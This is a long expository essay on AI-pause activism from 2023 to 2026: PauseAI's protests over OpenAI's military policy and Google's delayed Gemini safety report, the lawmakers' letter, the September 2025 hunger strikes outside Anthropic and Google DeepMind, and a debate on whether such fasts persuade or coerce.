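Shortly before the October protest, jacobjacob, a user of the online forum LessWrong, brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had joined the Meta protest with a sign that read "Careful Now". He was not sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully believe. Shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him if he thought there was at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

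Elmore replied that people do not hear a slogan as a detailed policy, and that from "Pause AI" they learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. She thought the slogan was true even though it left out detail, since she could want a pause without knowing how long it should last or exactly how it should work. She also thought it was hard to misread in a dangerous way, whereas someone could take a call for more alignment work as a reason to build AI faster.

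Miles worried that people would take "Pause AI" to cover all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore did want to pause deployment as well as development. Above all, she wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe, rather than everyone else to have to prove that they were dangerous. Miles had a point. PauseAI's written proposal exempted narrow systems a year later, but the slogan didn't mention the exemption.

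A more exact demand did not work well for Elmore either. She had thought that "Meta, don't share your model weights" was simple, but the amount of confusion astonished her. Some people found the protest too technical and others disliked its activist tone. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly thinking foreign companies could not build models as good as Meta's.

They also disagreed about how many arguments to use. Miles said that if a campaigner gives three reasons, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. He wanted to keep the danger of AGI apart from older complaints about technology, many of which had turned out to be wrong. Outside Altman's talk, Stewart had told Kahn about jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation before he mentioned extinction, and Foot's article about robots and BT jobs is the kind of mixture Miles feared. Elmore was not sure that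 the rules of debate applied to a public campaign. She said there were many reasons to pause. Steele's two reasons for protesting in London suggest that some supporters do not separate them.

By the end, Miles agreed that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he was still not convinced that campaigning for a pause would improve the world, because politics seemed too chaotic for him to tell. By contrast, Elmore had met an organiser of the October protest who was surer that the campaign was good than that a pause was. Miles came to suspect that the dislike of activism among people who pride themselves on being rational was itself irrational. He wanted somebody to campaign, though he did not want to become an activist himself.

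Elmore said that organising had not been fun, partly because so many in her own community disapproved. She got plenty of messages about what she should have done differently, "but nobody else will actually do it". One newcomer to PauseAI UK's protests wrote in *You should come to the AI protest* that they had been reluctant to go but were glad afterwards.

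## Protests over OpenAI's military rules and Google's Gemini report, 2024 and 2025

The pickets of 2023 mostly asked companies to support pausing AI, which none of them was close to doing. PauseAI later tried protesting against individual decisions that a company could reverse. In February 2024 it objected to OpenAI dropping a ban on military use, and in June 2025 to Google releasing a new model without a safety report. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US calls such a demand the "small ask" and pausing AI the "big ask".

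### OpenAI drops the words "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its products, banned any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military.

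OpenAI did not announce the change, but reporters noticed it within days. In The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), a company spokesperson, Niko Felix, defended "Don't harm others" as a broad principle that people could easily understand. Felix would not say whether it covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought OpenAI had replaced a clear ban with "flexibility and compliance with the law", a standard that much military activity meets. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 update only as a way to make the rules clearer and more specific.

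OpenAI soon gave a fuller explanation. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that the company was developing open-source security software with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had also begun talking with the government about preventing veteran suicide. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with the same DARPA project, a competition to build software that automatically finds and fixes security holes.

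### The protest of 12 February 2024

On a Monday evening four weeks later, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were going home. VentureBeat reported that they pleaded with the engineers to stop working on advanced AI. The event announcement demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon "and not take any military clients".

PauseAI had organised the protest with No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, who also co-founded Stop AI that year. The groups agreed about the Pentagon but not about AGI. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause" that could end once AGI was safe. Kirchner did not want anyone to build AGI, because he thought even safe AGI would make people lose their jobs and much of the meaning in their lives. He preferred research on whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

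Elmore saw the policy change as part of a pattern. Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when the board did so that November, he soon returned to the job. She asked what the point of such rules was if they never stopped the company from doing what it wanted.

### Whether the publicity misled people

One of the protesters was Mikhail Samin, who had his own website calling for a moratorium on AI. The next day, in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) accused Elmore of misleading people about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. He posted the complaint on the main forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

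Elmore had already corrected her first announcement, which said that OpenAI had changed its 2018 charter when it had changed only its usage policy. Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake but objected to the corrected version, which said that OpenAI had deleted the ban on "military and warfare" and that the Pentagon had then become a client. It left out the cybersecurity work, the talks about veterans and the ban on weapons that was still in the policy. It also described the old rule as one of the company's "ethical and safety boundaries".

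Samin had some evidence that this gave people the wrong idea. He talked to three participants the day after the protest, and all of them were surprised to learn what OpenAI was really doing for the Pentagon. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought the company's military work might be helping Israel. After hearing the details, one of Samin's housemates decided not to go. Samin argued that learning more of the facts should make people more likely to join a protest, and here it was making them less likely. His evidence covers only a handful of people, though only dozens took part.

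He also argued that the old policy had never stopped OpenAI from working with the military, because it covered people who signed up for the public service, and the company could always have made a separate agreement with the Pentagon. Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued similarly in the comments that terms of service are mostly promises by users to a company, so OpenAI had not broken a commitment by changing them.

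Elmore replied that it had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She had thought about the issue for so long that she no longer knew how it looked to a newcomer. Samin had raised the problem with her on 31 January, but she took him to be saying that cybersecurity work was harmless. That did not matter much to her, since she opposed any work with the military and called cybersecurity work "a foot in the door". Looking back, she would have cut the lines that implied OpenAI was being hypocritical. She found the charge of deception very hurtful.

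Samin was right about the effect of the announcement. A commenter called Jason wrote that a reader who knew nothing about AI safety would feel misled on learning the details, and would probably stop listening to the group. But he would not call the announcement deceptive, because that depends on what Elmore intended. His distinction between effect and intent seems right to me.

One sentence about what OpenAI said it was doing would have fixed the problem, and anyone who opposed all military work could still have come to the protest.

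His argument that the old rule made no difference is weaker. Makanju herself described the rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and said many people thought it ruled out projects like these. OpenAI also told Army Technology that it was "not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed the DARPA work. The rule may not have bound the company legally, but OpenAI cared enough about the wording to change it. Elmore was also right to worry about what OpenAI might do next. In other publicity, she had asked how anyone could know that it would not drop its remaining ban on weapons too.

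Habryka had stayed away from the protest, partly because military contracts seemed to have little to do with pausing AI. People who came to ask for a pause might find that PauseAI had counted them as supporters of a different cause. Each small demand brings in some people but puts off others.

### OpenAI's later work for the Pentagon

OpenAI kept the military as a client and took on much more sensitive work. In February 2026 it replaced Anthropic as the AI provider for the military's classified systems, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

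Anthropic lost that role after a dispute over the terms of its contract. Dario Amodei said the changes the Pentagon wanted could allow the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote. OpenAI signed its deal within hours.

On the evening of 28 February, people began writing in chalk on the pavement outside OpenAI's headquarters. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* describes a protest without megaphones or chanting. The messages included "Show the contract" and "Please don't help the government spy on Americans." On 3 March, 50 to 75 people rallied there for QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Employees watched from a second-floor gym, and another chalk message, addressed to them, read "Quit your job."

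The rally was probably about as big as the 2024 protest, but this time many more people were angry. Snappr News reports that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day, and that more than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. People knew the work was military but could only guess at the terms, so the protesters wanted to see the contract.

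Transformer also reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Elmore may therefore have chosen a good subject for a pause campaign, even though her announcement gave too little detail.

OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, still forbids customers to develop, buy or use weapons. It also forbids national security work without the company's approval, and lets OpenAI exempt chosen partners from some of its rules. Approved users must keep human judgement over the use of force. Samin's point about separate agreements is now part of the policy, and readers can learn rather little from the public rules about what the Pentagon may do.

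### What Google promised in Seoul

PauseAI's next small request concerned a public promise. On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 organisations including all three labs agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary and which no government enforces. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs. PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of them.

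In commitment I, the companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model at each stage of its lifecycle, including before they deploy it. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of tests by outsiders such as independent evaluators or their home governments. In commitment VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks.

A company could therefore keep both promises without letting any outsider test its model, if it had a good reason and said so. Neither paragraph sets a deadline. The document also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the British government is not Google's. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined earlier versions of Gemini, so people had reason to ask whether it had seen the new one.

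### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. Companies usually accompany such a release with a model card or system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Google published neither with this release, and Transformer reported that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. The details came out over the next five months.

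| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What it disclosed about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" | Nothing |
| 2 to 9 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release | Did not answer when asked about British and American government testers |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document on its tests | Mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
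| Late June | Published a longer report | Still gave no names |
| 29 August | Answered questions from TIME | Named the UK AI Security Institute and three companies |

Google's main defence was that the model was still experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said in early April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch. An experimental release was meant to give a limited group access to a model so that Google could improve it using their feedback. But by then Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME later pointed out.

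*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) argued that Google might be breaking its Seoul promise just by not answering the reporters' question about government testers. When the model card came out, Google called suggestions that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report once for each family of models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). He suspected that Google had not finished its tests before the release, but allowed that it may have finished them and held back the results. The update of 28 April reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

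PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out most of these dates. It claims that Google violated the "spirit" of commitment I and "explicitly" violated commitment VIII. The second charge is stronger. Google said it had tested the model before release, and commitment I leaves a lot of discretion over outside tests. But Google would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model, so it was not giving the explanation of government involvement that commitment VIII calls for. Google's best reply is that it did eventually explain this, five months late.

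### The mock trial of 30 June 2025

PauseAI held its protest on the Monday after a weekend conference for its members in London. It expected more than 100 people and afterwards called the protest its biggest yet. The protesters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's offices in King's Cross, where two men had stood with a banner in 2023.

The protesters did not ask Google for a pause that day, although PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* gives a moratorium as the group's ultimate goal. They had three smaller demands:

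- count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- say which governments and independent groups test each model, and when.

PauseAI conceded that the models of the time were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but it worried about the precedent. If companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, it saw little hope of holding them to their promises later, when competition would be fiercer and the models more powerful.

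Protesters talked about much more than model cards. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and warned that AI would "kill you and your kids". He wanted AI companies to be regulated like meat packers or hairdressers. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", and also talked about law graduates in Germany who were struggling to find work. Although the protesters had a precise demand, the article was mostly about extinction and jobs, and gave the Seoul promises only a few lines.

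Google DeepMind told Loubser that it was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting". It did not respond to any of the three demands.

### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of parliament. On 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis that made the same three demands and was signed by 60 British lawmakers. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. Fourteen of them sit in the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or in the parliaments and assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

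The letter mentions estimates that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but it does not call for a pause, so a politician could sign it without taking a view on whether AI development should stop. It also answers Google's main defence, arguing that a model open to the whole public "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

Google said that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a company statement that its models went through safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". That was true but left out the timing. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Google did not say when the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had started.

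So the institute could not have warned anyone about a problem before the public had the model. Google could still argue that the institute had seen the model before the full launch, which is why PauseAI's demand for a plain definition of "deployed" mattered.

Elon Musk's company xAI had done worse than Google, publishing no safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish the Gemini model card. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by, and that companies' voluntary commitments were "just not working".

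### What Google did with later models

Google was quicker with its next major model, publishing Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the month the model came out. The framework is Google's own set of rules for severe risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or hacking. Google DeepMind's safety page now links to its reports and lists a new version of the framework from April 2026.

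Google was still slow to name outside testers. After the release of Gemini 3, a reader of the blog thezvi complained that Google had not named them and saw no reason for this. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, without giving dates.

PauseAI's request was feasible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows that Anthropic had disclosed this kind of detail about one of its models. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of that model on 22 September 2025 and looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts to preserve itself.

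On this evidence, Google moved towards the second demand and part of the third. It may have done so because of the protest, the letter or the bad press, which had started three months before the protest.

### Ending a relationship and keeping a promise

Elmore asked OpenAI to give up a client, which it had never promised to do. Most of what outsiders knew about the work came from OpenAI itself, so a short announcement could easily lead people to imagine something worse. Google, by contrast, had made a written promise. Anyone could compare its text with the dates, and a reporter could check whether Google had kept it by asking one question.

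PauseAI simplified again in its call to protest, describing the March release as having "No external evaluation" when the public knew only that Google had not disclosed one. But it also published a timeline and quoted the commitments, so a sceptical reader could see where it was exaggerating. People who saw the OpenAI announcement would have found this much harder.

Google's promise was easier to enforce partly because it was modest. The company could meet all three demands and still build more powerful models as fast as before. OpenAI would have lost more by giving up its Pentagon work, particularly after the deal of February 2026, but it too could have kept training new models.

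Holding companies to what they have signed could also lead other companies to decide that it is safer to promise less. If Google had promised nothing in Seoul, PauseAI would have had no broken promise to protest.

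## The hunger strikes of September 2025

Three days after PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter to Demis Hassabis, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Over the next two weeks, three other men began fasts, two outside Google DeepMind in London and one on a livestream from India. Their demands went far beyond a timetable for safety reports. Reichstadter told Anthropic to stop developing advanced AI, and the men in London wanted Hassabis to say that his company would stop if its rivals did.

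### A letter to Dario Amodei

Reichstadter's last meal before the strike was chicken and pasta on 31 August. After that he had only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. On 1 September, the first day of the strike, he brought a letter for Dario Amodei to Anthropic's building at 500 Howard Street. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reports that he delivered it to Amodei's desk, but he told The San Francisco Standard that he sent it through the security guard in the lobby, so he probably went no further himself. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, dates the letter to 2 September. Delivery that day is quite possible, since 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday.

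Reichstadter said that in the letter he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the wider race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger. Reichstadter said he would wait outside the office for an answer.

He also wrote a public statement, which someone reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*. In it he asked the company's staff to stop work and to make sure the public knew about the "urgent and extreme danger" of the race. He called on everyone else who understood the risk to say so: "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real."

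Reichstadter had also fasted in April 2022, for about two weeks, outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, Morgan writes. He first learned about the dangers of AGI around 2000, while studying maths and physics, according to SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. He then ran a jewellery business in Florida, and he told Zhou that he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about AI.

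It is not clear whether Reichstadter was fasting for Stop AI or independently. Morgan says he left the group in August, but Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, describes the fast as a Stop AI protest. On the sixteenth day, Reichstadter was still recommending a Stop AI website to viewers of an online interview.

### Two fasts in London

Michaël Trazzi began his fast in Pancras Square, outside Google DeepMind's headquarters, on 5 September, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. Other sources are consistent with that date. Business Insider reported that he was on his third day on Sunday 7 September, and Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, linked to his announcement on the 6th.

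Trazzi was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. He had studied computer science and AI, then worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024. By the time of the fast he was making films and short videos about AI policy. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay based on a conversation with him on his fourth day, he said he did not believe the models of the time could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared recursive self-improvement, which he thought would more likely than not arrive before 2030.

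Denys Sheremet, a student, flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. The San Francisco Standard reports that the two men started together, but Trazzi seems to have been alone for the first day or two. ThePrint reports that Sheremet came later and ended his fast on 23 September after 16 days, so he probably began on the 7th. Unlike Reichstadter, Sheremet set a limit at the start, planning to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

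Trazzi announced that he was outside DeepMind to support Reichstadter, and later wrote that he would probably not have been there without Reichstadter's example. But Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that nobody had coordinated the protests in advance, and that he urgently welcomed the help.

### What they asked for

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop whatever its competitors did. He gave The San Francisco Standard three demands:

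- stop endangering lives by developing AI;
- use the company's resources to halt the global race through international negotiations;
- have Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives.

The third was a fallback. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins. He planned to fast until Amodei agreed to meet him, so the company could probably have ended the strike with a short meeting and continued training Claude as before.

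He did not oppose all AI. He told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems" that did not carry the same risks. He ultimately wanted the world's superpowers to agree to prohibit advanced AI, and he admitted to Zhou that nobody knew how long that would take.

Trazzi borrowed much of Reichstadter's wording, including the call on managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. Trazzi also made one concrete request, which Sheremet repeated word for word. They asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if "all the other major AI companies" agreed to do the same. They did not ask him to meet anyone or justify himself.

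| | Reichstadter to Anthropic | Trazzi and Sheremet to Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Stop developing advanced AI | Say publicly that the company would stop if the others did |
| What rivals must do first | Nothing | Every major company must agree to stop |
| The wider race | Use the company's resources to end it | Do everything possible to end it |
| If the chief executive refuses | Meet Reichstadter and explain | No alternative offered |

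Reporters sometimes confused the two strikers' demands. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter had set no such condition.

Trazzi was not entirely consistent either. His written statement is about *developing* frontier models, but he told Business Insider he wanted DeepMind to promise that it "would not release any more frontier models" if the other labs stopped releasing theirs. He again talks about releases in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*. The difference matters because a company that promised only not to release its models could still train them and use them for its own research, which would leave open what Trazzi said he feared most. The written statement is the safer guide to what he meant, since he chose its words himself and Stop the AI Race, the group he went on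 to lead, also asks for a pause in development.

### Days on the pavement

Anthropic had just raised about $13 billion from investors when Reichstadter set up his chair. He changed the number on his chalkboard every day. When SFGATE visited on the second Tuesday, he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat, drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker working in Anthropic's building had given him.

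He talked to passers-by and to any reporter who came. He later said that many people he met on the street told him straight away that AI would end up killing everyone. He told Wilkins that he was "holding up okay", although his body would by then have been burning fat for energy. He also asked angrily why people were sitting there while the companies put their lives at risk, and suggested, with an expletive, that they lock the companies' doors shut. He had been arrested for doing that at OpenAI and expected to go on trial for it that month.

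On Friday 12 September, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with Reichstadter among signs warning about AI and said that she might start a hunger strike too. They had met about three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. She talked to The San Francisco Standard about jobs, privacy and the energy that data centres use, while he talked mostly about the danger to everyone's lives.

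The newspaper's reporter had come that afternoon expecting to watch a video call between Reichstadter and Trazzi. Reichstadter said that Trazzi had suspended his strike, and the reporter found Trazzi's post about it on X. The next morning Reichstadter spoke instead to Sheremet, a younger striker. He advised him on vitamins and electrolytes, and told him the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there.

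"Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," Reichstadter said, alluding to the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if ten righteous people are found there, but ultimately destroys it. At the end of the call, Sheremet told Reichstadter to keep it up.

In London, Trazzi had a board like Reichstadter's, showing the day of the strike and the words "stop the AI race". He wrote that all kinds of people stopped to offer support, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. This is his own account, and people who disapproved may just have walked past.

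Trazzi, a filmmaker, knew how to get attention, and at one point he gave three interviews in 24 hours. Trazzi's *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter* lists coverage of the London strike by The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde. This was a lot of coverage for a protest that never involved more than two people at once. The sources that describe PauseAI's much larger mock trial in June mention no comparable coverage.

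The reporters did not always present the message as the strikers would have. Wilkins's first article said that AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came, and that AI companies talked about a race partly to impress investors and scare regulators. Much of the rest was about StopGenAI, an unrelated group that worries about people losing paid work. Zhou gave Reichstadter's argument more room, but also quoted the scientist Gary Marcus saying that advanced AI did not work very well yet. Still, all of these articles explained that a man was refusing food because he thought the company he was protesting against might get everyone killed.

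### The livestream from Bengaluru

Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, was the only one of the four who did not fast outside a lab. He streamed his fast on YouTube. On his eighth day, he said in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* that he was still willing to go to a lab if someone would sort out his visa and funding, and that "$20k will fix it."

ThePrint calls Samuel Shadrach a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and the University of California, Berkeley, and says he finished in Delhi in 2023 and completed an AI safety programme at Berkeley. He then stayed away from the subject for a while. In an interview during the fast, he said that when he returned, AI had become far more capable while "the same people" were making "the same boring speeches" about safety (Shadrach, in *Samuel Shadrach interviewed*). He put the chance of superintelligence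 by 2035 at 40% to 50% or more.

Shadrach wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research, which no company could have given him. He did not expect to persuade the labs. He wanted the general public to understand how serious the situation was, and he acknowledged that he was seeking attention. As well as warning of extinction, he told ThePrint that whoever controlled a superintelligence might end up ruling the world, perhaps "just a handful of AI CEOs".

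Shadrach promised to fast for at least 18 days and said from the start that he would not fast to death. He wrote that he might consider it if superintelligence were more likely than not to arrive within a year, but "thankfully we are not there yet". When a reader asked why anyone in power would give in to a striker who had ruled out dying, Shadrach repeated that he was trying to reach the public.

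According to ThePrint, the comments on his channel were more about his health than about AI, and one viewer told him that the strike was not working and he should find another way. On X, where the other strikers were also posting, one user compared them to "a boomer protesting the internet".

He did at least link the strikes. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he asked Reichstadter about subjects from fundraising to why Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who predict human extinction from AI, was not also on hunger strike. "People can find many different reasons not to do things," Reichstadter answered. He compared his protest to the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his count police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren, and which he believed had led directly to the Civil Rights Act. He meant that people who make personal sacrifices can change what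 a whole country thinks. The Birmingham march, however, involved thousands of people.

### How the fasts ended

Trazzi stopped first. On 11 September he wrote on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. He had considered the strike relatively safe because it had been short, and medics near King's Cross had been willing to help in an emergency. "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues," he wrote. Hassabis had not made the statement Trazzi had asked for.

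Sheremet stopped twelve days later, within the three weeks he had allowed himself, and also without a statement from Hassabis. Hassabis did not publicly answer a question about a conditional pause until January 2026.

Reichstadter continued his fast until about the end of the month. Morgan and Futurism both give its length as 30 days, roughly twice as long as his fast in Miami. The exact last day depends on the method of counting. His chalkboard marked 1 September as "Day 1", which would make 30 September the thirtieth day, but some reporters counted only the full days that had passed, so their counts were one day lower than the board's.

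| Striker | Place | Dates in 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, 45 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 to about 30 September | 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi, 29 | Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September | About a week |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | About 7 to 23 September | 16 days |
| Samuel Shadrach, 24 | Bengaluru, online | From about 11 September | At least 13 days |

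Shadrach's dates are the least certain. ThePrint reported that he was on day 13 when Reichstadter was on day 23, so he must have started around 11 September. He was still fasting when the article came out, and complained that "nutrient deficiencies are probably wrecking me". It is unclear whether he reached the 18 days he had promised.

None of Reichstadter's three demands had been met when he began to eat again. He had not got a meeting, Amodei had not explained himself to him, and Anthropic was still developing frontier models. His closing statement was harsher than his first. He no longer asked the company's staff for anything, and wrote of "this malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race", which he said corrupt and inept governments were protecting.

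Trazzi made a 22-minute documentary about the London strike. A private donor gave $2,700 towards the editing, and Trazzi asked for more on a crowdfunding page that misdates the strike to September 2024. He announced the finished film in January 2026 in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. There he presented it as his answer to Mikhail Samin, the critic of PauseAI's Pentagon protest, who had doubted that the hunger strikes would do any good.

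## Whether hunger strikes against AI companies are right or useful

Mikhail Samin posted his objections in September 2025, during the hunger strikes, and asked the strikers to stop. He wrote of his "great empathy and deep respect" for their courage, shared their fear of AI, and had joined a protest outside OpenAI the year before. He said he would give his own life for a small chance of preventing a disaster, but he did not think these fasts offered that chance.

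### Samin's four conditions

Samin thought a hunger strike could be very powerful under four conditions:

- the demand is just;
- the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing;
- the striker has a wise strategy;
- a group of supporters stands behind the striker.

Samin thought the 2025 fasts failed mainly because no AI company was likely to give up its main business over a hunger strike by a few outsiders, and because the public would not blame a company for refusing. In his view, most people did not already believe that AI was an emergency, and seeing someone fast would not explain why it might be. Samin had talked to Guido Reichstadter before the strike at Anthropic and came away thinking that Reichstadter was fasting because it felt like the proper thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting". He also expected most of the wider movement to think the strikes ineffective.

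Michaël Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to the strike in London, and Samin agreed. Trazzi had asked Demis Hassabis only to say that Google DeepMind would stop if its rivals did. He thought the request was reasonable, given Hassabis's public statements about safety, and that the company might well give in. He also denied casting Hassabis as a villain and asked Samin to show him where he had.

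Samin answered that a hunger strike makes its target look evil whatever the striker says. He argued that the striker suffers until someone else acts, so anyone who doesn't want the public to think badly of the target should choose another kind of protest. Someone else asked whether every protest implies that its target is doing wrong, especially when the wrong is causing human extinction. Samin thought other protests could condemn a decision without making the person behind it look evil. He had a point, but it is weaker for a striker like Denys Sheremet, who had said in advance that he would stop within three weeks, so nobody could have blamed Hassabis for much suffering.

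Reichstadter was less careful than Trazzi. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes his remark that the companies are "trying to kill you and your family". He could have argued that they were reckless, but nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic wants to kill people.

Samin also thought that Trazzi had asked for the wrong thing. He argued that the other companies would almost certainly not stop unless the American government made them, so Hassabis's promise would never take effect. Samin would have asked Hassabis to tell the government to stop every company, including his own, perhaps on condition that China did the same. One commenter thought the London request was clever because the promise would never take effect, so Google DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and the campaigners would get a lot of publicity.

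Samin's demand was better aimed, because a government could bind all the companies at once. Trazzi's demand was easier to grant, but Hassabis did not grant it during the strike, which counts against Trazzi's belief that he might.

Samin said he would partly change his mind if any of Trazzi's interviews went viral in the United States with a good message. Most of the coverage Trazzi later listed was European. Samin also doubted that sympathy from Google DeepMind's employees would change much, since some were already more pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky and still worked there.

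### Whether a fast persuades or coerces

Mohandas Gandhi fasted many times during his campaigns in India and wrote about when a fast was fair. *Non-Violent Resistance* (Gandhi, 1951), a collection published after his death, explains his method of satyagraha, which means holding on to truth. The campaigner tries to win over opponents with patience and sympathy, and accepts suffering instead of inflicting it. Gandhi believed this suffering "opens the eyes of understanding" where argument alone had failed, but he admitted that even a fast could become coercive.

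In 1926 Gandhi ruled that nobody should fast against an opponent, only against their "nearest and dearest", and only for that person's good. Metta Center's *Fine Line* (2016) quotes this rule and explains that it was meant to keep fasting a way of persuading people by opening their hearts, rather than coercing them to give in unwillingly under social pressure. Both 2025 protests break the rule, since Dario Amodei and Hassabis were strangers to the men outside their offices.

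Gandhi did not always follow this rule himself. In 1933 he fasted in prison because the government would not let him campaign against untouchability from there. According to Gandhi Ashram Sevagram's *My Non-violence*, officials never agreed to his demand but released him when their doctors thought he had only days to live, which is hard to see as a change of heart.

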